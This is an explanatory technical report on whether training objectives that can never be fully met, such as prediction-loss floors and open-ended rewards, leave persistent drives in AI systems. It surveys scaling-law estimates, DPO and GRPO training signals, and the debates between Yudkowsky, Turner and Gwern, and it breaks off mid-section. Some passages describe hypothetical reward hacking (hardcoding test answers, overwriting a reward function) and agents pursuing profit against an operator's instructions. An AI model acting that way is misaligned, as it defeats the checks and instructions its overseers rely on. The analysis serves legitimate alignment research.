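# Training objectives that can never be fully reached, and whether they leave lasting drives in AI systems

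## Objectives that training can never fully satisfy

Developers train modern AI systems with an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system until its outputs do well on some measure, called the training objective. Many of these objectives can never be fully met. A program that predicts text cannot predict all of it, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and a trading program rewarded in proportion to its profit could always have earned more. Companies then use such systems as agents that write code, browse the web and spend money on someone's behalf. Some writers on AI safety expect these agents to keep pushing for more than anyone asked of them. The question is whether training on objectives that can't be fully met contributes to that behavior.

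### Training and deployment

The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* describes how training sets a language model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of real text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 99%, the loss is 0.01. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more text. The result is a base model, which only predicts text. Developers usually then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and after that on people's preferences between responses, often by reinforcement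 learning.

Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it a correct answer. The system tries something, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) assigns a reward, a single number for how desirable the result was. Training then makes well-rewarded actions more probable. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Definitions*, part of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes a language model's policy as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. The model's weights store this policy.

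During deployment, the period of use after training, a user's new question has no true next word on record, so there is no prediction loss to compute. Developers also normally update the weights in training and then hold them constant, a pattern that *SoftModel* (2026) describes as near-universal. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) give practical reasons for this in *Learning on the Job*, including the cost of computing infrastructure, the risk that new learning overwrites old, and the new safety evaluation that every update requires.

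A model with frozen weights can still behave differently from one day to the next, because its behaviour depends on the text it is given. Tablan and colleagues gave frozen models a searchable store of lessons from earlier attempts at simulated bank customer-service tasks. When the lessons drew on corrections, the success rate of one model, Mistral Large, rose to 2.6 times its baseline. An agent can therefore improve in use without further training. Some models do continue to be trained after release, however. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company, which makes a code editor, turns users' interactions with its Composer model into reward signals, adjusts all the weights and releases a new version, in a cycle of about five hours. Each version's weights still stay fixed until the next version replaces it.

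### Four kinds of unreachable objective

The word "unreachable" can describe four different situations. Prediction loss has a floor above zero. Some losses have a lower limit that training can keep approaching but never reach. An open-ended reward has no upper limit. Other goals are bounded but impossible to achieve.

A biased coin is enough to show how the floor works. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and a model has to state a probability of heads before each toss. Write p for the coin's true probabilities and q for the model's. The average loss is −Σ p ln q, summed over heads and tails, and it splits exactly into two parts:

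loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p, measures the randomness of the coin. The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The proof in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) shows that the entropy does not depend on the model's weights, and that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The entropy is therefore the loss floor, and the divergence is the excess loss that better prediction could still remove.

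For this coin the floor is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.6109 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A model that predicts 60% instead of 70% has a loss of −(0.7 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.4) = 0.6325 nats, so its excess loss is 0.0216 nats.

| Model's probability of heads | Loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 0.632 | 0.022 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0 |
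| 90% | 0.765 | 0.154 |

The model that predicts 70% still has a positive loss, but it can't improve, because any change to its prediction would make the loss worse. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains the same quantities as lengths of code, which makes the floor easier to picture. Transmitting a thousand tosses of this coin takes about 881 bits with a code designed for the right probabilities and about 912 bits with a code designed for 60%. Better prediction can remove the extra 31 bits, but it can't reduce the length below 881.

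Language works the same way, except that nobody knows the true probabilities. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, note that a model's loss on human text is only an upper bound on the entropy of that text, and that the bound tightens as models improve. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone how much of it is above the floor. The floor also depends on what the predictor can see. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies it with the entropy of the output given the input, which is the loss of the best possible predictor from that input. A predictor with a film of the coin leaving the thumb would have a lower floor than one without.

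A coin with two heads has no randomness, so its loss has a floor of zero, which training can approach but never reach. A language model turns internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every option a probability above zero as long as the scores are finite. If heads leads tails by a score of z, the loss is ln(1 + e^−z), which is 0.0067 at z = 5 and 0.000045 at z = 10. Raising z always lowers the loss further but never brings it to zero. The loss for the 70% coin, by contrast, reaches its floor exactly, at z ≈ 0.85.

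Training can never fully satisfy this loss partly because of how developers measure success. A guide from the publisher Manning explains that developers do not train directly on accuracy because it jumps between right and wrong, so small changes to the weights give no usable signal. They use a smooth substitute, such as this loss, that does provide one. A model that assigns 51% probability to the right answer every time has perfect accuracy, but its loss is 0.67 and can still fall a long way.

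An open-ended reward can always be higher, at least as measured. Profit is the standard example. Reinforcement learning aims to maximize expected cumulative reward, and that definition sets no maximum. Developers often use a discount factor to give later rewards less weight, and the RLHF Book notes that this makes infinite sums converge. If no single step can earn more than 1 and each step counts for 99% of the one before, the total cannot exceed 100. But discounting does not cap the total if a single step can earn any amount. Other rewards have a maximum. If the grader gives 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, a policy that always passes earns the maximum reward.

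A bounded goal can also be impossible to reach. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The product determines what comes next, so the entropy is essentially zero, but for large primes the model would have to do the factoring within the small, fixed amount of computation it spends on each token. Anyone can check the right answer, but the model can't compute it within that limit. A target below the loss floor, such as a loss of 0.5 on the 70% coin, is impossible no matter how much computation the model has. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* considers firms whose quality requirements fall below this floor and concludes that they should redefine the task, since neither larger models nor more context will help.

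### Three meanings of "optimization pressure"

Arguments about how these objectives affect a system often use the phrase "optimization pressure", which has three easily confused meanings.

Training pressure is the push that the training signal exerts on the weights. It requires a loss or a reward, and a procedure that updates the weights in response. The pressure ends when the updates stop, no matter how much excess loss remains.

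Another is the set of dispositions that training selects, meaning the habits of response that did well and so ended up in the weights. These need not be about the objective. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues this from evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction without making reproduction the content of people's thoughts. Someone doing arithmetic is thinking about numbers, and a monk takes a vow of celibacy with a brain that selection shaped for having children. The post also cites research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude tracks the position in the line with spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to make comparisons. Prediction training produced that mechanism, but it represents line length rather than loss. These examples show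 that a selected disposition can have nothing to do with the objective, though not that this is always so. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives reasons why training might favour motivations aimed at reward or at something causally close to it, and researchers dispute how often that happens.

The remaining meaning is run-time pressure, a push towards higher values of some measure while the system is in use. A program might request a hundred answers from a frozen model and keep the one that a grader scores highest. Or the model itself might list several plans and pick the most profitable because its instructions mention profit. Either push can be strong even if training left no lasting drive in the model, and an operator can remove it by changing the program or the instructions.

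### The claim in its strongest form

The claim examined here, which combines all three, is that a system will keep acting as if unsatisfied if training never brought it to its target. The best material for this claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplements to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* argues that hard problems reward tenacity. A system that gives up at the first obstacle will not cure cancer, so training on harder and harder problems should yield systems that are "driven". The drive need not match the training target. Early humans who wanted hot meals and sharper axes left more descendants, even though descendants were not what they wanted. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* adds that a single preference that never satiates keeps the whole set of preferences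 from satiating. A person's need for oxygen is satiable because it stops influencing choices once there is enough. But even a machine that wanted only to paint a particular car red could keep using resources to become more certain that the car was red. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that training will not reliably find a deep disposition to stop at enough, because pushing in one direction is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing by a limited amount.

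These arguments concern the preferences of very capable agents, and a training loss is not a preference. They also don't depend on the objective having been unreachable, since hard tasks with a clear finish would reward tenacity just as well. Concluding that an unreached target leaves a system unsatisfied requires a further assumption, that the distance remaining at the end of training affects what the system pursues. A reply to Yudkowsky's essay on predictors objects to this type of inference, arguing that what a loss function "would like" a system to do reveals very little about what the system will do. Yudkowsky's own conclusion was about ability. He argued that predicting text is not complete at human level, so training on it need not stop there, which can be true even of a system that wants nothing.

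Hunger is a difficult case for the claim, because reproductive success has no upper limit, yet selection for it produced an appetite that a meal satisfies. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that ancestral selection made people care a great deal about food, and that they can now satisfy this desire cheaply. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since their oxygen example is similar, and rely instead on the argument about sums. But that argument shows only that some preference will remain unsatisfied, not that it will be strong enough to govern what the agent does. Many people who would like more money still stop work at six. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a more capable agent can do more with the same effort, so even a lazy one might make very large changes if they were easy to make. That seems right, but the outcome then depends on how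 strong the remaining preferences are and what the agent must give up to act on them, and the shape of the training objective determines neither.

### Three tests for a persistent drive

A persistent drive is a tendency, stable across situations, to keep increasing some quantity even when the instructions do not ask for it or the task is done. Neither long hours of work nor a high score is enough to show that a system has one.

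The conflict test checks whether a system still pursues the trained quantity when its instructions conflict with doing so. An agent that maximizes profit because its operator told it to is only obeying. But suppose training rewarded profit and the operator now asks for the lowest prices that cover costs. If the agent still sets prices slightly higher, that is evidence of a drive. A text predictor is trained for predictive accuracy, so its test needs a request that conflicts with accuracy, such as one for text that is hard to predict.

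The completion test is whether an agent continues after its task is finished. The task needs a definite end, and the agent needs clear confirmation that it has reached that end. Otherwise, an agent that keeps checking its work may just be unsure whether it is done. The example of the machine that keeps making sure of the red car is hard to assess partly because it doesn't separate continuing after the task is finished from being unsure whether it is finished. There must also be something more to gain by continuing, because stopping when there is nothing left to gain is not evidence either way.

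The breadth test checks whether the same tendency appears in unrelated situations. An agent that hoards points in one game may have learned a habit that suits that game. If it also gathers points in a different game, money in a simulated shop and praise in conversation, it may have a general drive towards whatever the grader seems to count, or it may readily adopt the goal that each setting suggests. Repeating the conflict test in each setting helps distinguish between these two explanations.

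A system should pass all three before anyone concludes that it has a persistent drive. Testers also need to check the setup the model runs in. A loop that keeps restarting a frozen model until its score rises will continue past the end of a task regardless of what the weights contain, so a tester has to switch the loop off before drawing conclusions about the model.

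## How much training signal is left near an unreachable minimum

The height of the loss floor has no effect on training pressure. The gradient determines how training changes the weights, and it depends only on how the loss varies with them. Adding a constant such as 5 to the loss everywhere would leave the gradient unchanged, and the loss floor is a constant of this kind. Training can therefore still be lowering one model's tiny loss when it has no way to lower another model's high loss.

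### The gradient at the floor

If z stands for the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and token y comes next, the loss is −z_y + ln Σ e^z, with the sum running over all tokens. The slope of this loss is q − 1 for the token that came up and q for every other token, where q is the model's probability for the token in question. A token with true probability p comes up a fraction p of the time, so its average slope is

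q − p

Training raises the logits of tokens whose probability the model underestimates and lowers the logits of those it overestimates. Once the model's probabilities match the true ones, these changes average to zero.

For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model that predicts heads with 60% probability has a loss of 0.632 nats. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit for heads is −0.1, so training raises that logit. When the model predicts 70%, the slope is zero, although the loss is still 0.611 nats. For a coin with two heads, a model that predicts heads with 90% probability has a loss of only 0.105 nats, but the slope is also −0.1, so the training signal is equally strong.

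Individual tosses still move the weights when the loss is at its floor. For the model that predicts 70%, a head gives a slope of −0.3 and a tail gives +0.7. But over a hundred tosses, about 70 heads and 30 tails contribute −21 and +21, which roughly cancel, so the weights jitter with no consistent direction.

The gradient can also vanish while excess loss remains. Suppose a model can't distinguish two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 50% of the time. If both coins are flipped equally often, the best single prediction is 70%. The slope is −0.2 for the first coin and +0.2 for the second, and these cancel because the same weights produce both predictions. The model's average loss is still about 0.10 nats above the floor, and further training won't reduce it. A model that could distinguish the coins would do better. The distance to the floor is therefore only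 an upper limit on how much further training can reduce the loss.

### How far current models are from the floor

To estimate the floor for human text, researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fits the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b to the losses of more than 400 models, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens of training text, and the other constants come from the fit. As N and D grow without limit, only E remains, so E estimates the minimum loss. The fit gives E = 1.69 nats per token, which the paper identifies with the entropy of natural text. In the paper's derivation, A/N^a is how far the best possible model of a given size stays above that minimum, and B/D^b is the loss added by making a single pass over a limited amount of text.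 More training of the same model could remove only B/D^b.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) revised the estimate of E to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. It recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their estimate had differed because they averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 points from the same experiments and got 1.89 or 1.91, depending on whether the fit used the logarithm of the loss or the loss itself.

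These revisions affect the excess more than the floor. The table applies each formula to Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team went on to build. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Fit | Floor E (nats per token) | Excess from limited size | Excess from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 |
| 2026 (fitted to the loss itself) | 1.91 | 0.080 | 0.038 |

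The estimated loss that further training could remove fell almost fourfold between the first row and the last, although no one trained a new model. I would not rely much on the last figure, because Chinchilla used several hundred times as much computation as the largest run in that fit.

*Skaling* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty: ordinary runs barely constrain E, because the other constants can shift to make up for a wrong value.

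The estimated floor also depends on the formula used. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same models of computer code. Hoffmann's formula gave a substantial floor, and the other gave one close to zero. The paper defends the low figure on the grounds that in any finite dataset, a long enough passage occurs only once and so fully determines the next token. That is true of a stored file but not of new text. In a record of a million coin tosses, any run of a hundred is almost certainly unique, so a model with enough memory could "predict" every toss in the record but would do no better than chance on a new one. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) found in *Know Your Limits* that this difference matters in practice. Models trained to approach the estimated entropy of each token, but not to go below it, did better on new text than models trained without that limit.

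Which floor applies depends on how often training repeats its data. Chinchilla's training run went through its web pages about 1.2 times, Wikipedia 3.4 times, and most other sources less than once, so the floor for new text applies to most of its data.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give a recent estimate for open-weight models. They measured losses on web pages collected in August 2026, which reduces the chance that a model had already seen them. Their best-fitting floor is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334, compared with 0.340 for Kimi-K2-Base and 0.395 for the older Qwen2.5-72B. On the central estimate, about 5% of DeepSeek's loss is above the floor, compared with 20% of Qwen's. On the lowest estimate, DeepSeek's figure would be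 22%. The top of the range is little evidence of whether DeepSeek has reached the floor, because the researchers capped the range at DeepSeek's own loss, which the floor can't exceed.

In the model families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted, the remaining excess over the minimum shrinks as a power of model size, with exponents between 0.19 and 0.31. Halving it by size alone would therefore take roughly 9 to 38 times as many weights.

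Other extrapolations show that a model's limit can easily be mistaken for a limit of the text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolated the losses of four model families on C4, a large collection of web pages, and got limits between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character. Ravanbakhsh's team measured another model, GLM-4.5-Base, at about 0.60 bits per byte on C4, and in English a byte is roughly a character. GLM may have memorized some of C4, which dates from 2019. If it didn't, the higher figures are limits of the models in that study rather than of the text. The extrapolated limit also depends heavily on the type of text. For OLMo, one of those models, it was 1.20 bits per character on poetry and 0.69 on Wikipedia.

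### Losses with no finite minimum

For the coin with two heads, the gradient never reaches zero, because no finite logit reaches the minimum. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out where training takes the weights in such cases for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. If s is this total, with its sign flipped when the right answer is no, then s is positive whenever the classifier is right, and the logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e^−s).

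Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gets every example right. Doubling those weights doubles every s, which lowers the loss on every example without changing any answers. Larger weights can therefore always achieve a lower loss, and the proof shows that the gradient is not zero at any finite setting.

The weights therefore grow forever, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, t, while the loss falls like 1/t. For a single example, the slope of the loss is about e^−s once s is large, so each step increases s by an amount proportional to e^−s. With suitable units this makes s about ln t, which is 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. A thousand times as much training therefore doubles the weights and reduces the slope to a thousandth of its earlier value.

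Meanwhile, the boundary between yes and no settles down. If two examples have totals of 10 and 20, the slope for the nearer one is about 22,000 times as steep. The examples nearest the boundary therefore end up determining its position, which converges on the one that leaves the widest gap between the yes and no examples. Convergence is slow, and the error typically shrinks like 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why classifiers can keep improving on new examples long after they stop making mistakes on their training data.

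This is a clear example of an unreachable objective, and training on it produces a fixed rule that gives its answers with growing confidence. The theorem covers only linear classifiers trained by plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that other optimizers can settle on different boundaries. Many developers use weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards zero at every step. A fixed penalty on the size of the weights gives even this loss a minimum at finite weights.

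### One-sided preferences

Preference training can put a language model in the same position. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the training data are pairs of responses to a prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Training compares the model with a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The margin m is

m = β × (change in log-probability of the preferred response − change in log-probability of the other)

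where β is a constant that the developer chooses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the loss as −ln σ(m), where σ is the logistic function. This equals ln(1 + e^−m), the same curve as for the classifier.

If people prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a margin of m = 0.85, as for the biased coin. If they always prefer A, a larger margin always lowers the loss. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues analysed DPO's weaknesses and proposed an alternative. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes their experiment on an artificial choice problem, in which DPO was prone to overfitting and the alternative could avoid it.

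A one-sided preference can take a model far from its reference copy, even though the constant β is supposed to keep the two close. With β = 0.1, a margin of 5 requires the odds of A over B to rise by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, and the loss would still fall if they rose further. The alternative loss, (m − ½)², is smallest at a margin of exactly one half, which requires multiplying the odds by about 148 with the same β. Past that point the gradient reverses and pushes the margin back down.

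Any pair that only one person has labelled looks one-sided, even if half of all readers would have disagreed, so the objective keeps pushing the model towards the preferred response. In practice the effect is less extreme, because the same weights handle many similar pairs, where conflicting labels pull in opposite directions, and because developers stop training after a limited number of steps. An endless push of this kind would make some responses extremely rare. Once a rejected response has a probability of one in a billion, lowering it further changes nothing that a user would notice, though the change in the weights may disturb other responses.

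### Tasks that a model already solves

Reinforcement learning has no loss floor of this sort, but its signal can also disappear. A common method has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with each other. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training language models this way, gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

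Training makes the actions in an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and earns 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. With seven right answers, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each success has an advantage of 0.125/0.331 = +0.38 and the failure has an advantage of −0.875/0.331 = −2.65. With eight right answers, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

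| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

The model therefore stops learning from that problem once it reaches the maximum reward. As it gets closer, fewer groups give any signal, but the signal from those that do doesn't steadily fade, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up small differences. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all eight attempts right in 92% of groups, and learns nothing from them.

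An open-ended reward, by contrast, keeps producing training pressure for as long as some attempts score higher than others. Suppose seven attempts at a trading task each earn $100 and the eighth earns $101. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one of the eight to solve a maths problem. It would also get +2.65 if the amounts were $1,000,000 and $1,000,001, because subtracting the mean removes the level of earnings the attempts share. If all eight earn the same amount, the pressure stops, even if they could have earned much more.

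Groups without any signal waste computation, so developers filter them out. DAPO's "dynamic sampling" requires at least one right and one wrong answer in each group. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes how the system samples more problems than it needs and discards those with an accuracy of 0 or 1, so every remaining problem contributes to the gradient. As the model improves, problems it now always solves drop out, and some that it never used to solve come in. When too few useful problems remain, the developers need to find harder ones.

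Later work has tried to get more training signal from hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's filter mostly keeps problems of middling difficulty, because a very hard problem usually produces eight failures and is dropped along with the easy ones. Its method varies the number of attempts to give hard problems a better chance of producing a success. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but increases the advantage of rare right answers on hard problems. Filtering doesn't always help, however. In experiments with groups of eight, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling raised the quantity that training directly optimizes but not the model's accuracy, and used considerably more computation.

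A model trained this way gets all of its signal from problems that it still sometimes fails. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training on harder and harder problems rewards tenacity, because an extra check or a second approach may make the difference between success and failure on such problems. But the rising difficulty comes from the developers' choice of problems. Within any one attempt, a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the model gains nothing by carrying on afterwards. A discarded problem has no effect on the weights, so the model is not penalized for having solved it. The filter alone does not show whether a habit of persistence carries over to finished tasks.

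### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are predictors not imitators* argues that, because language models are far from perfect prediction, training on human text doesn't limit them to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Besides the products of two primes, it gives the example of web pages that list hashes, which are scrambled codes, each followed by the text that produced it. Computing a hash from a text is easy, but predicting the text from the hash requires breaking the code. Scientists can write a paper's results section after seeing what happened in their experiment, but a model has to predict the results. It also has to predict the mistakes that people make without trying. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

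Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he too expected such training to produce systems much smarter than humans in the limit, but he thought the task's difficulty mattered little for a model nowhere near that limit. He compared this to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but winning a third of the time is easy. Christiano also guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task is easier than doing as well as a human at the human task.

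His analogy is more precise when stated in terms of gradients. A player that guesses at random is far from the best possible score, but almost no small change to its weights would bring it closer to breaking the encryption, so training gives it almost no signal for learning to do so. The same is probably true of Yudkowsky's hashes, where partly knowing how to reverse a hash doesn't improve the prediction. It isn't true of the scientific paper, because a model that knows slightly more chemistry can assign slightly more probability to the right result, and training rewards each such improvement. The essay's most striking examples may therefore matter least to training, while the ordinary ones support its conclusion better.

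Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, argued that the comparison between the two tasks fails because human brains also predict their sensory inputs, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, and the impossibility of that task reveals little about them. In Kulveit's view, what a system learns depends on its architecture and on how it uses limited computation. In later comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, a defender of the essay answered that it was about the gradient at a human level of ability, where better inference still lowers the loss, and not about perfect prediction. I think both sides can be right, since Kulveit accepted that prediction doesn't cap a model at human level and objected only to Yudkowsky's argument for that conclusion.

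A lower loss also does not always mean more ability. The commenter titotal imagined a model trained only on chess games between humans. It would lower its loss by predicting the moves people make, including blunders, and a chess engine trained to win would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that many texts give the outcome before the events. If the game records name the winner first, a good enough predictor could play at a superhuman level when given a heading that names its side as the winner. In that case the ability is in the weights, but the model uses it only when the text implies strong play.

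The remaining signal is also spread unevenly across tokens. Another commenter, Ward A, pointed out that the loss counts every token equally, so in a sentence about the capital of Kenya, predicting the word "capital" matters as much as predicting the country. Most tokens are easy, and models learned them long ago. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as models grow, their disagreements with each other are increasingly concentrated on the difficult tokens. An average excess of 5% can therefore include a few tokens on which a model still has a lot to learn.

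A later reviewer of the essay said the question had little practical importance because developers now supplement human text with synthetic data and training on human feedback. In reinforcement learning with filtered tasks, developers can maintain a training signal as long as they can find problems that the model sometimes fails.

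## What a trained model keeps from its objective

When training ends, the loss or reward stops acting on the model, so any lasting effect has to be in the weights already. The weights contain no record of how far the model was from its target. Suppose a model trained on the coin that lands heads 70% of the time is predicting 60% when training stops. It stores a logit of 0.405 and still has 0.022 nats of excess loss. Another model, trained on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, reaches its lowest possible loss at the same logit. The two models are identical and will behave identically in any later use, even though only the second reached its target.

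Falling short of the objective can therefore affect a model's later behaviour only if it changes the weights that training produces. This is possible in a model with billions of weights, and researchers disagree about what training tends to leave in them.

### How a drive could survive training

Suppose a company trains an agent to run simulated shops, using profit as the reward, and then deploys it to run a shop for a charity that wants the lowest prices that cover costs. The agent may have learned to infer how a task is graded and act on that. In the charity's shop, it might conclude that shop tasks are graded on profit, and raise the prices.

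Training may instead have left the model with habits that once raised its score, such as adding 20% to the wholesale price. It would then overcharge the charity's customers without representing profit or reward. Or it might have learned a general procedure for pursuing whatever goal its instructions set, by estimating demand, comparing suppliers and checking the accounts. In that case it would use the same skills to keep prices down.

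All of these agents could have earned the same profit in training, but different things would change their behaviour. The reward-seeking agent should lower its prices at once if it becomes convinced that its grader now rewards low prices. The agent with the habit would keep adding 20%, and an instruction from the charity would be enough to change what the goal-following agent does. A real agent is probably a mixture of these. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) covers all of these cases with the term "cognitive pattern", which means a computation inside an AI that influences its actions and that selection can strengthen or weaken.

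### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed the assumption that an agent trained by reinforcement learning wants reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The assumption is easy to make because textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward.

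In one of the essay's examples, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If none of those computations concerned the button, the press doesn't strengthen any interest in it. The AI may later learn what the button does, but that knowledge gives it no reason to press the button. Doing so would make the AI more inclined to press it again and less inclined to pick up trash, so an AI that cared about trash would have a reason to leave the button alone.

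Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Turner also argues that the theorems showing that some reinforcement learning methods find the policy with the highest reward rely on conditions that don't hold in practice. An agent would have to explore so thoroughly that it tried even disastrous actions. For example, someone who never tries cocaine gets no reinforcement for seeking it, however rewarding it would have been.

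The essay extends the point to prediction, since a loss also changes a model without automatically becoming something the model pursues. In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerned model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly from rewards, without learning to predict what each action will lead to. The group-comparison methods that developers use on language models work this way too.

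The original essay allowed that agents might have weaker, secondary values about reward, and that training on many kinds of task might reinforce thoughts about reward across all of them. It did not analyse models that had already learned from text, which Turner later acknowledged was an important gap. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

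Turner also responded to readers who thought that reward hacking had refuted the essay. A model that hardcodes the answers to a program's tests has found an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification, but this doesn't show that it values the reward signal. Overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number would be much better evidence. In this report, reward-seeking also includes cases in between, where a model works out what its grader will check but never touches the reward function. A model's written reasoning may not show which case applies, because "to get a higher reward" can simply mean "to do well".

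### Models that learn to pursue reward

The writer Gwern replied that a model-free method can train a model that itself learns or plans. For example, a machine might have two levers, one of which pays more often, and the better lever might sometimes change. A network with no input can only learn a fixed choice, such as always pulling the left lever, and will keep making it after the better lever changes. If the network sees a record of its past choices and payoffs, training can teach it to infer which lever is currently better. It will then change levers after a run of losses, even though its weights are frozen.

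Suppose the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Each unrewarded pull of the favoured lever quadruples the odds that the levers have swapped. If the odds were 1 to 99 beforehand, they are 64 to 99 after three unrewarded pulls in a row and 256 to 99 after four, so the network should switch after the fourth. The training algorithm doesn't do this calculation, but networks that approximate it get more reward.

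This network pursues reward at run time, at least on this machine. It would do so just as well if its training had reached the best possible score, because it learned to track payoffs as a result of the levers changing, not as a result of a shortfall in its own results.

Other participants in the debate pointed to systems that plan explicitly, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It searches ahead for moves with a high estimated chance of winning, so the reward it trained on directly affects its choices. One commenter argued that people also plan for important decisions, and that more capable agents will plan better and pursue reward more consistently than people do.

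But Gwern noted that training can also turn planning into habit, because planning takes a lot of computation. On the two-lever machine, a network could save computation with the rule "switch after four losses". That rule would fail if the levers began to pay out 60% and 40% of the time, because the same starting odds would then call for switching only after twelve losses in a row.

Gwern's example shows that a model could pursue reward even if its training algorithm only reinforces actions. Turner's central point still holds, since high reward in training doesn't establish that the model pursues reward. The disagreement is mostly about how often training produces models that do, which depends on what training selects.

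### How a trait spreads during training

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the same equation for language models. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability. For a trait that is visible in the response itself,

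change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

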